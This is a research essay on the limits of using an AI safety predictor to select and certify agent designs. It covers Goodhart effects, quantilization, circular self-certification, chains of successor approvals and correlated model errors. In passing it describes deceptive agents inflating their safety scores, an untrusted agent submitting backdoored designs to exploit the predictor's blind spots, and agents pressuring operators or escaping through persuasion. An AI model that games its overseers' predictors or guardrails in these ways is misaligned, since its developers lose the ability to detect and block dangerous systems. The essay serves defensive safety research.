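When scores can contain blunders, scoring 1,000 designs gives a worse result than scoring 100. The 1,000 have a 63% chance of including at least one blunder, and a design whose score is raised 10 points by a blunder will almost certainly win, regardless of how safe it is. A developer who knew about the blunders could discard any score near 10 as too good to be true and recover nearly all the lost safety, but one who assumed normal errors would halve the score to 5 and still think the design was very safe.

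Too much searching only wastes effort in these examples, but it can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the wasteful case "weak" and the harmful case "strong", and prove that the tail of the error determines which occurs. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome gets worse as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's.

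Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. For normal distributions, they found that the expected safety of designs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of true safety, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is negative if unsafe designs tend to get inflated scores. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as in the first example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −1/4, so each extra point of apparent safety would mean a quarter of a point less real safety. Deceptive agents could create this pattern if the skills that make them dangerous also make them look safe. Majka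 and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which selection drives the goal all the way to its minimum.

There is little evidence about which kind of error a safety predictor would make. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, on tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring text found only small gains. But the models were small by current standards, and the researchers doubt that such models' errors are independent of the answers' quality.

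### Searches that look for mistakes

The errors discussed so far were present by chance, and selection favored the designs that had them. A search that learns from the predictor's answers can move toward such errors, which partly explains why the rankings from Lin and colleagues' predictor became unreliable. That search involved no opponent with goals of its own.

An untrusted agent that helps write the designs would be such an opponent. Suppose that one design in a million contains a back door but still gets an excellent score. A random sample of 1,000 designs would have only a 0.1% chance of including one. But an agent that could recognize such designs could submit 1,000 of them, and the developer would be certain to pick one. Even a very low error rate on ordinary designs would not protect the developer in this case. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general pattern, in which an agent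 selects first, knowing how somebody else will select afterwards.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this mechanism out because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their scores. It warned that the patterns it measured might not hold for models that could.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to compare fewer designs. If the predictor's errors are ordinary, scoring 100 designs instead of 1,000 lowers the chosen design's true safety by about half a point. If there are rare blunders, scoring fewer designs raises true safety by more than that. The best number depends on how common blunders are, which the developer may not know. The count has to include every design that the predictor's scores helped to eliminate, so if a generator tries 10,000 variations and shows people the ten that score best, the count is 10,000.

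Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how strongly the predictor's estimates influence the choice of design. The developer takes designs from a trusted source, such as those that competent engineers would ordinarily write, ranks them by estimate, and picks one at random from the top 10%. Each design is then at most ten times as likely to be chosen as in a purely random pick, so the chance of choosing a disastrous one rises at most tenfold, whatever mistakes the predictor makes. If one design in 100,000 from the trusted source would be disastrous, the chance of choosing such a design is at most one in 10,000.

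With ordinary errors, a random pick from the top 10% is less safe on average than the top design out of 1,000, with a true safety of 1.2 compared with 2.3. With rare blunders, the pick from the top 10% still averages 1.2 and one from the top 1% averages 1.7, while the top design averages only 1.0. *Embedded Agency* gives the intuition that typical outputs avoid the failures that extreme optimization runs into. But a pick from the top 10% can be up to ten times as likely to be dangerous as a random design from the same source. That limit is worthless if most of the source's designs are dangerous, as they might be for a new kind of superintelligent agent.

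A developer can also rank designs by a cautious lower bound on their safety, which penalizes designs the predictor is unsure about. But the usual bound fails when it is used to search many designs for the safest. It subtracts 1.64 standard deviations of error from the estimate, and a single design's true safety will exceed it 95% of the time. For the top-ranked of 1,000 designs, the bound averages 2.9, and the true safety falls below it about 80% of the time.

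To be 95% confident that all 1,000 bounds hold at once, the developer would have to subtract about 3.9 standard deviations. The winning design's bound would then average 0.7, low enough to rule out many designs worth building. A bound from the correct posterior would be about 1.1 and would remain valid however many designs the developer compared, but computing it again requires the right prior and error model.

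The remaining remedy is to evaluate the winning design again. In the example, a new estimate with independent errors would average 2.3, because those errors had no influence on which design won. The same predictor would probably repeat its mistake, and other models help only to the extent that their mistakes differ from its own. Training a small version of the design would provide new evidence, but it would take time and computing power and might be somewhat dangerous.

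The developer also has to keep the fresh test out of the search. If the developer keeps trying designs until one passes, the test becomes another score that the search optimizes. If a test passes 1% of dangerous designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 dangerous candidates will pass. Fresh results can still help during a long search if the developer adds them to the predictor's data, as Lin and colleagues did. But a failed test of a dangerous agent could do much more harm than a failed machine-learning experiment, which only wastes computing power.

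### Training the predictor and the policy together

Bengio discussed a version of this problem in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Developers would use the predictor to help obtain a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. If they trained the policy separately and it was much smarter than the guardrail, it might find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, as people find jailbreaks for chatbots today.

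He proposes that developers use one neural network as both policy and guardrail and train the two roles together. The predictor would put a confidence interval around each estimate of harm, and developers would avoid optimizing the policy heavily wherever the guardrail is uncertain. He concedes that a completely adversarial case is hopeless, because every guardrail is imperfect and a determined opponent will find a way past it. But he argues that developers who control the training of both parts don't have to create such an opponent.

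The reply is a good answer to an opponent that looks for the guardrail's mistakes. Developers could apply the same idea to design search by training the generator of designs together with the predictor. This approach helps less with mistakes that selection picks up by chance, because a search can land on the most overrated of 1,000 designs even if nothing is trying to exploit the predictor. It also depends on the predictor being uncertain where it is wrong. Suppose the confidence intervals flag 90% of the blunders in the earlier example, so that one design in 10,000 still has an undetected blunder. The chance that a search of 1,000 designs includes at least one such design falls from 63% to about 10%, but it returns to 63% if the search covers 10,000 designs.

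The estimate and its confidence interval also come from the same network, so a misconception might affect both. Bengio said he has a recipe for training the uncertainty estimates, but that the safety argument does not need a hard guarantee for them because its mathematical assurance comes from elsewhere.

That assurance does not extend easily to design search. The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues relies on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors. But a search selects a single design, so one sincere overestimate of its safety may be enough to get a dangerous agent built. The argument does not cover such sincere mistakes, and it leaves adversarial questions for later work.

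A search that adapts to the predictor's answers may steer toward the rare questions on which the predictor is confidently wrong. If the paper's convergence assumption holds, such mistakes become rare with enough training. If one question in a million drew such a mistake, a search over 1,000 typical designs would have at most a 0.1% chance of including one. But this result assumes a fixed distribution of questions, and an adaptive search changes which questions come up.

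Developers could measure part of the problem before considering any dangerous designs. They could search thousands of designs for a harmless property, such as accuracy on a new benchmark, then train the top-scoring designs and some chosen at random. If the top-scoring designs fell short of their predicted scores by more than the random ones did, the difference would show how much the search had inflated the scores. Repeating this with larger searches would show whether rare, large prediction errors had begun to determine which design scores highest.

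## Circular reasoning in certifying the predictor and its successors

Training agents to find out whether the predictor scored them correctly takes time and money, so developers may be tempted to ask the predictor instead. It could estimate how reliable its own answers are, check the answers of a copy, or approve the agents and predictors that come after it. But the plan's fifth premise is that developers can establish that the predictor is trustworthy without relying on its own judgment.

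### Two kinds of circularity

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) distinguishes two ways an argument can be circular. In logical circularity, the conclusion is one of the premises, as in "The predictor is reliable, therefore the predictor is reliable". In epistemic circularity, people have grounds for accepting the premises only if they rely on the source whose reliability is in question, even though the conclusion is not one of the premises.

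Alston's main example is sense perception. Someone could list many beliefs that people formed by looking, note that 97% of them were true, and conclude that the senses are reliable. The conclusion is not one of the premises, but finding out which beliefs were true requires looking again or reading an instrument, which also means looking.

A developer could reason in a circle when certifying a predictor. Suppose the predictor has made 1,000 forecasts about whether agents would intend to deceive their users. Nobody can observe an intention, so the developer grades the forecasts by asking the predictor what each agent intended. The grades will be excellent whether or not the predictor understands deception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes a simpler case from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. A driver named Roxanne believes whatever her gas gauge shows.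 Each time it reads "full", she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is accurate, though she has never checked the tank.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this. Alston argued that an epistemically circular argument can justify its conclusion if the source is reliable, because people can be justified in believing their eyes without first showing that eyesight is reliable. He later conceded that the same could be true of crystal-ball gazing. Such an argument therefore cannot distinguish trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, which the developer needs to do. It also cannot persuade anyone who doubts the source, because they will doubt the premises too.

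The encyclopedia also describes a sensitivity condition: a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if the belief were false. This condition has problems as a general theory of knowledge, but it works well as a standard for tests. A check on a predictor is informative only if an untrustworthy predictor would probably get a different result from a trustworthy one.

Alston called a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability must use premises from that source. Sense perception is probably basic. People can check most of a predictor's answers by running an experiment or checking a proof, so the predictor is not basic for those answers. But it could become basic in practice for questions that people have no other way to answer, such as what an agent much more capable than its developers intends to do.

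### How much a self-report is worth

In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid wrote that it would be ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Bayes' rule gives the reason. In terms of odds, it says that

posterior odds of honesty = prior odds × P(result | honest) / P(result | dishonest)

Suppose the prior probability that a predictor is honest is 0.7, and that both honest and dishonest predictors are certain to answer "I am honest". The fraction on the right is then 1, and the posterior probability is still 0.7. A long, thoughtful explanation of why the predictor is honest would not help either if a dishonest predictor could write one just as good.

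Now suppose the developers have an external test that 95% of honest predictors pass and 50% of dishonest ones pass. The ratio of these pass rates is 1.9, so a pass raises the odds of honesty from 7:3 to 13.3:3, a probability of about 0.82. A failure would lower the probability to about 0.19. If dishonest predictors learned to recognize the test and passed it 95% of the time, the test would provide no more evidence than the self-report.

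Self-reports are more useful when developers doubt the predictor's accuracy but have outside evidence that it is honest. A predictor could mark each answer as reliable or unreliable. If past answers marked "reliable" were right 95% of the time and the rest only 60%, the marks are useful on similar questions. Their usefulness depends on a record of which answers were correct, and somebody other than the predictor has to compile it.

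### Copies of the predictor and agents built from it

Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a second instance of the Scientist AI could guard the first when the stakes are high. Their design also requires identical calls to give the same result, so asking an exact copy to confirm an answer provides no evidence that the answer is correct. Asking the copy whether releasing the answer would do harm is more useful, but it is unlikely to catch a gap in knowledge that both instances have.

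A separately trained second predictor is a better check, but how much better depends on why the predictors make mistakes. Suppose each of two predictors wrongly approves 2% of dangerous proposals. If their mistakes are independent, both approve a dangerous proposal only 0.04% of the time. If three-quarters of each predictor's mistakes come from a gap in the data they share, both approve a dangerous proposal about 1.5% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 2% rate for one predictor alone.

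The same difficulty arises when the predictor certifies an agent built from it. The 2025 paper suggests that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its own guardrails, would be a good starting point for stronger guarantees. If the predictor has no stake in outcomes, it has no reason to favor an agent built from it. But if it wrongly judges some way of pressuring operators to be harmless, the agent may use that method and the predictor will approve it.

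Bengio wants to train the policy and the guardrail in one network so that they share knowledge. A certifier trained this way shares the agent's blind spots, but the agent may be able to outwit a separate one. Developers could use both, since the two are likely to fail in different cases.

### Danger as the posterior measures it

The 2026 safety argument contains a circle of a subtler kind. Bengio and colleagues write P_n for the Bayesian posterior given n pieces of data, H for the harm that the designers want to prevent, and Q for the trained predictor. They measure the danger of using Q behind its guardrail as

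a_H(Q) = logit P_n(H | the system releases Q's guarded answers) − logit P_n(H | the system never answers)

Here "logit" means log-odds, and a negative difference counts as zero. Q is dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds A_safe, a limit that the designers choose. So P_n is both the training target and the theorem's standard for danger.

This definition uses P_n rather than Q's own estimates, so a bad predictor's estimates cannot make it count as safe. But the definition can still fail when P_n itself misses a hazard. Suppose that releasing a system's answers would raise the chance of its escape from 0.1% to 20%, through a kind of persuasion that the data barely cover, but that under P_n the chance would rise only to 0.12%. The true increase in log-odds is about 5.5, but the increase under P_n is about 0.2. With a limit of 1 on the increase, a predictor that matched P_n perfectly would count as safe.

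The theorem would still be correct in this case, because it concerns what the evidence and the prior make foreseeable. Bengio and colleagues state that safety is relative to the posterior, not to the truth, and that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. Every risk assessment has this limitation, including those by human engineers. Developers can bring the predictor closer to P_n with more computing power, but they need more or better data to bring P_n closer to the truth.

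The argument also needs the guardrail to be adequate for the posterior, meaning that a_H(P_n) is at most A_safe. Checking each answer separately does not establish adequacy, because small risks can add up. Someone must check or assume it for each harm and each way of deploying the system.

Nobody can compute P_n exactly, so a developer might try to check adequacy by asking the trained predictor how risky its whole deployment would be. That check is epistemically circular, but it can reveal some errors. Suppose the predictor estimates that each of 1,000 answers would raise the log-odds of H by 0.01, and that all of them together would raise it by 0.1. If the effects are additive, the total should be 10, so at least one of the estimates is wrong. A developer can find this error by arithmetic, without trusting the predictor. But if the predictor wrongly estimated the effect of each answer as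 0.0001, the estimates would add up to 0.1 and the developer would not detect the error.

### Chains of certification

A chain forms when one predictor approves a successor, which later approves a successor of its own. Suppose the chain has ten handovers, and each trustworthy predictor has a 98% chance of approving a trustworthy successor. The chance that every predictor in the chain is trustworthy is 0.98^10, or about 82%. For the whole chain to reach 98%, each handover would need to be about 99.8% reliable.

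In the extreme case where all errors have a common cause, there is a 2% chance that one misconception corrupts all ten approvals, and otherwise all ten are sound. The chain is then 98% reliable, which is better than with independent errors, but later predictors cannot discover the mistake and extra reviewers from the same line do not help. If each reviewer misses a flaw 2% of the time, the chance that three reviewers all miss it is 8 in a million with independent errors but still 2% with fully shared errors.

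A constant 98% may also be too optimistic, because each new system could be harder to judge than the last. If the failure rate rose by one percentage point per handover, from 1% at the first to 10% at the tenth, the chain would be about 57% reliable. The failure rates are also estimates. If developers took the 98% from the predictors' own reports, they might not notice that the true figure was 90%, which would make the chain about 35% reliable.

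Good results at every step do not rule this out. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of updates that each raise the score on a limited test while lowering the true score. Suppose each successor gains one point on tests that last a day and loses two points on problems that take a month to appear. After ten approvals, the measured score is 10 points higher and the true score, which counts both, is 10 points lower.

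When the successor is another predictor, certification may also conflict with consequence-invariance, which covers predicted effects as well as actual ones. If a laboratory repeatedly retrains a successor until the current predictor forecasts that it will do little harm, the retraining seems to violate consequence-invariance, which the successor's own safety argument depends on. Applying a fixed check to each successor once, with no retraining in response, would select much less strongly for favorable forecasts.

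A predictor can also pass its errors to its successor through the training data. If it helps decide which statements in the next dataset count as proved, some of its mistakes will reach the successor as established facts. Training the successor more thoroughly would then make it more confident in those mistakes.

Developers can reduce the damage by passing on reasons along with verdicts. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), which discusses AI agents that supervise other agents, points out that errors build up unnoticed when each layer has to trust the endorsement of the layer below. Anyone in the chain can examine a reason if the record is intact and its claims can be checked. For a predictor, this would mean keeping the experiments, proofs and intermediate statements behind each approval, so that people who found a problem at the eighth handover could go back and re-examine the third.

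### Limits from mathematical logic

Several theorems limit this kind of certification without ruling it out altogether. Moser and colleagues consider an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed update to a program. They construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Either verdict is wrong, so no gate can accept all improvements and reject everything else. They also prove that no randomized gate can have an error rate of at most one-third on every possible update.

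A predictor with a cutoff for approval is a gate of this kind, so it cannot be right about every program that an untrusted agent might write. It does not have to be, because a gate that rejects everything it cannot verify can avoid all bad approvals, though it will also reject some good designs. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can reliably find improvements if it runs a limited test on a finite list of candidates, although "improvement" then means a better score on that test.

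Löb's theorem (1955) shows that if a proof system can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already has the answer.

This creates a difficulty for an agent that acts only on what it can prove and wants to build a successor that reasons in the same way. It cannot foresee all the successor's decisions, so it would need a general proof that whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe. Since the two use the same proof system, the agent would have to prove that its own reasoning is sound, which Löb's theorem prevents for any consistent system. It could give the successor a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. However, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems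 that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes earlier constructions of endless sequences of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

The Scientist AI gives probabilities, and Löb's theorem does not carry over directly to probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) make this point in *Understanding Trust*, crediting Stuart Armstrong. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. Roughly speaking, when asked how probable a statement is, given that its later self will rate the statement above 95%, the reasoner answers at least 95%.

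The result needs an exception for paradoxes. An example is the sentence "My later self will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the later self gives it 50% or more, the sentence is false, so the earlier self should not defer. The theorem handles such cases by giving the earlier self only approximate access to the later probabilities. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), these reasoners also do not expect their later beliefs to err in any particular direction on balance.

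So Löb's theorem does not prevent a predictor from giving a successor a high probability of being trustworthy, but none of this work shows that the probability would be correct. Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify it, so an agent with a bad goal could trust a successor that shares it. They prove that certain idealized agents would not prefer to modify themselves, but one of the proofs assumes in effect that the agent already believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

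A formal proof of the predictor's own soundness would not help either. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent, so a system's proof of its own consistency provides about as little evidence as a predictor's answer that it is honest.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that certifying individual stages of a self-modifying AI never amounts to certifying that it will stay safe, and that having another self-modifying AI supervise it only shifts the problem to the supervisor. This objection applies more to agents than to the predictor. In the 2026 design, the predictor keeps no memory between questions and its training ends before people use it, so a check on one version still applies to the same system until the next training run. An agent that kept learning while in use would need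 new checks.

### Instruments that check other instruments

A defender of the plan can reply that science has always worked this way. People check thermometers against other thermometers, and every check of an instrument ends with somebody trusting their eyes. If epistemic circularity ruled out trust, people could trust nothing. The encyclopedia makes the same point about requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. They would need a second source to establish the first one's reliability, a third to support the second, and so on until they came back to the first.

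This is a good reply to anyone who wants a predictor free of all circularity. But thermometers are a useful check on one another because they work differently. One relies on the expansion of a liquid and another on the electrical resistance of a wire, so they are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Two predictors trained on the same data with the same method are more likely to share errors, like two thermometers from one faulty batch.

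Defenders can also appeal to coherence, since a source that made random mistakes would soon contradict itself. Suppose a developer asks a predictor ten pairs of yes-or-no questions, where each pair asks the same thing in different words. A predictor that answered at random would give matching answers on all ten pairs only about 0.1% of the time. But a predictor with a systematic misconception could also answer consistently. The table assumes that reliable and systematically mistaken predictors both pass this test 95% of the time.

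| Type of predictor | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 70% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Wrong at random | 20% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Systematically mistaken | 10% | 95% | 12.5% |

The test nearly eliminates random error, so it is worth running, but it leaves the reliable type seven times as likely as the systematically mistaken one, the same ratio as before. Lammenranta argues more generally in *Circularity and Stability* that coherence fails as an outside evaluation of people's sources of belief. Bengio and colleagues expect that systematic misconceptions usually lead to contradictions somewhere, which would make coherence tests more useful for a predictor.

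The comparison with the senses is also weaker than it looks. Alston defended trusting the senses on the practical ground that people have no alternative, since they cannot investigate any question without using some established way of forming beliefs. But developers can wait to rely on a new predictor until they have better evidence about it, so they can reasonably hold it to a higher standard than people hold their senses.

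### Which circles are harmless

Circularity is harmless if the predictor's answer only suggests where to look, or if somebody can verify the answer without trusting the predictor. For example, a predictor may help find a proof because a simple program can check it. Rejections are also safer to accept than approvals, since a mistaken rejection usually leads developers to discard a good design, while a mistaken approval could release a dangerous agent. Other uses need evidence that doesn't depend on the predictor.

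| Arrangement | Harmless use | Outside input needed for approval |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor assesses itself | Marking answers as uncertain | A record of its accuracy, graded against results it did not supply |
| A copy guards the predictor | Looking for contradictions and harmful answers | A checker with different data and a different design |
| The predictor certifies an agent built from it | Rejecting designs and suggesting trials | Trials in which people measure the agent's behavior directly |
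| The predictor certifies a successor that will certify the next | Finding proofs and flaws that people can verify | New evidence at every handover, from outside the chain |

Outside evidence can make a long chain much safer. Suppose an independent audit caught 80% of the untrustworthy successors that the predictors approved in the chain of ten handovers, and developers replaced them with sound ones. The failure rate per handover would fall from 2% to 0.4%, and the chain's reliability would rise from 82% to about 96%.

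The predictor also must not control which evidence people collect. Suppose there are 100 possible tests, and a dishonest predictor would fail 30 of them. If it chose which ten to run, it could pick all ten from the 70 it would pass. If the developers drew ten at random, it would have about a 2% chance of passing them all.

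## Independent checks on the predictor's answers

An outside check on a predictor is most useful when its mistakes have different causes from the predictor's. Developers could use other AI models, logic tests, proof checkers, experiments or human judges as checks, and researchers have begun to measure how much some of these help.

### Counting independent opinions

Suppose n predictors estimate the same quantity. Each one's error has a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is n + n(n − 1)ρ. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

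ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If ten predictors have independent errors, this variance is 0.1. If ρ is 0.6, the variance is 0.64, equivalent to about 1.6 independent predictors (1/0.64). The variance can't fall below ρ, so any number of such predictors would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

Pass-or-fail checks work similarly. If two checks each miss a fraction p of dangerous designs, and their misses have correlation ρ, then a fraction p² + ρp(1 − p) of dangerous designs gets past both. With p at 1%, that fraction is 0.01% if the checks are independent and about 0.6% if ρ is 0.6. At that correlation, the second check misses about 60% of the dangerous designs that the first one missed.

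### How similar AI models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

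Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated less accurate models because it marked mistakes they shared with it as correct, and it underrated more accurate models because it sometimes marked their correct answers wrong. A developer who used a language model as the grader could overestimate or underestimate the predictor's accuracy.

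Several studies measured ρ or something close to it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models judge which of two chatbot answers was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) asked 15 small and medium-sized models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) collected forecasts from three older models on 568 questions. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software.

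| Study | Opinions combined | Correlation | Independent opinions they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
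| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 models | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Spiro | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The figure for forecasts overstates how far the models share misconceptions. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By that definition, the errors of two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1 even with no misconceptions, because neither could foresee the part of the outcome that was due to chance.

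In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, one system looked significantly better than another only because the test treated the judges' correlated votes as independent. A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone did not show which one.

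### Seeds, developers, data and priors

The cheapest way to get a second opinion is to rerun the same model or retrain it from a different random seed. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of two judges differing only in their seed correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Adding the second seed was equivalent to adding only 0.11 of an independent judge. In the estimation study, averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

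Repeated runs help more when each run can gather its own evidence. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that averaging ten runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searched the web improved its Brier score by 6.6%.

Checking a predictor's answers with another developer's model adds less independence than one might expect. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within one company (0.40). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and use common tests. Combining systems can still be worthwhile. In an experiment on AI-written software that the paper cites, a majority vote of three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

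Leading models and small open ones shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while three of the leading models alone reached 93.3%. A weaker model may therefore be more useful outside the vote, where its disagreement can show developers which answers to check.

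The Scientist AI's design is another reason to expect shared errors, because its predictors are trained to approximate the same Bayesian posterior. Two predictors that matched it perfectly would give identical answers, including the same mistakes wherever the data or the prior were misleading. Comparing predictors trained from different random seeds can reveal a poor approximation to the posterior, but not a flaw in the posterior itself.

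To look for such flaws, developers could train predictors with different priors or data. In the earlier audit example, a single alarm led to a probability of 31% with one prior and 4% with another. A gap that large means the evidence is too weak to settle the question. Developers could also leave out one source, such as a laboratory's own safety reports, and see whether the answer changes.

### Searching many predictors for dangerous ones

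Bengio and colleagues propose a search to test their safety theorem, which developers can also carry out by training with many seeds. Developers would record the loss of many untrained and many trained networks, then red-team predictors with nearly equal loss, concentrating on the loss levels where training usually ends.

Such a search can refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare but cannot prove it, as the paper acknowledges. One method the paper suggests for this search adds random noise to training, so that the network moves among many possible settings.

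A search that finds no dangerous predictors still provides some evidence of safety. If a red team found none among 100 trained predictors, developers could be 95% confident that training produces a dangerous one less than about 3% of the time, assuming the red team would recognize every dangerous predictor. If it would recognize only half of them, the limit rises to about 6%, and even 3% is far too high when the harm would be catastrophic.

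Recognizing a dangerous predictor is itself difficult. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so a red team would need a substitute, such as a simulated deployment, and that substitute could miss the same hazards as the posterior.

Developers who find a dangerous predictor should treat it as evidence against the training method. If they just discarded it and deployed one of the others, they would be relying on the red team to have caught every dangerous one.

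### Tests of logical consistency

Some mistakes are visible even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for judgments that could not all be right. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's record.

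*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests forecasts against ten logical rules and measures violations by the profit that a bettor could guarantee. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A bettor can sell the forecaster a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Another rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. In more than half of the tests of this rule, OpenAI's o1-mini broke it at least as seriously as a forecaster whose two probabilities add up to 110%.

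More consistent models tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 between overall consistency and accuracy, depending on the questions and the measure. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) had 15 models forecast stock returns, and the models' rankings by consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make forecasts ten times as inconsistent, so developers should include such details in their tests.

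These comparisons between models do not show that a consistent answer is likely to be right. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the tests. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly consistent.

Repairing an inconsistency can also make an important answer worse. Suppose a predictor gives a 90% probability that an agent is safe and a 30% probability that it is unsafe. The closest consistent pair is 80% and 20%. If the agent is safe, the total squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the probability assigned to "safe" moves further from the truth.

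Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing inconsistent forecasts. Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent values improved accuracy by 2.8%, while asking a language model to reconcile them reduced accuracy by 4%. A model they trained to reconcile forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them removed over 80% of the inconsistency and improved accuracy by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. An inconsistency therefore seems most useful as a reason to reexamine the arguments behind the forecasts.

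A consistency test also becomes weaker evidence once developers train on it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster to satisfy particular rules, it did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other rules. But *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes research in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced inconsistency without targeting it. The Scientist AI's training penalizes inconsistency directly, so passing a familiar test would be weaker evidence in its case than in an ordinary language model's. Developers should keep some kinds of test out of training.

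### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. Gaps in the predictor's training data do not affect the checker, so a proof it accepts can be trusted even if an untrusted system wrote it.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not express what people wanted to know. For example, a proof that an agent cannot send data out of its test environment applies only to the channels in the formal description. People have to read the statement and its assumptions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. If they use a language model to formalize their question, it may make a mistake that the predictor also makes.

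Such a mistake could also spread to later predictors, since proved statements enter the training data as plain facts.

### Experiments with hidden results

A laboratory can run experiments, keep the results out of the predictor's data, and compare the predictor's forecasts with those results. This comparison can expose mistakes that every available model shares, because the results do not depend on what any model predicts.

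Suppose the predictor gives 95% to each of 100 separate statements about new training methods, and 80 turn out to be true. If it were well calibrated, about 95 would be true, typically give or take 2, so the predictor is clearly overconfident on such questions. Developers could then treat its 95% forecasts on similar questions as 80%. With only ten statements, eight or fewer would be true about 9% of the time even if the predictor were well calibrated, so eight out of ten would be much weaker evidence of overconfidence.

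It is hard to keep results hidden from a predictor. Spiro's questions had all been resolved already, and on 27% of them all three models gave extreme and correct answers, a sign that they may have seen the outcomes in training. Wen and colleagues' system did worse on unpublished ideas than on its main test, which could also point to leaked results, although the unpublished ideas may have been harder. Jaffe and Sherburn did not allow experiment descriptions to refer to other experiments, because those references might have given away results.

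How good a predictor looks also depends on the naive rule it is compared with. In Jaffe and Sherburn's data, repeating the last score gave a larger error (0.608 on their scale) than repeating the best score so far (0.561), so a predictor would look better compared with the last-score rule.

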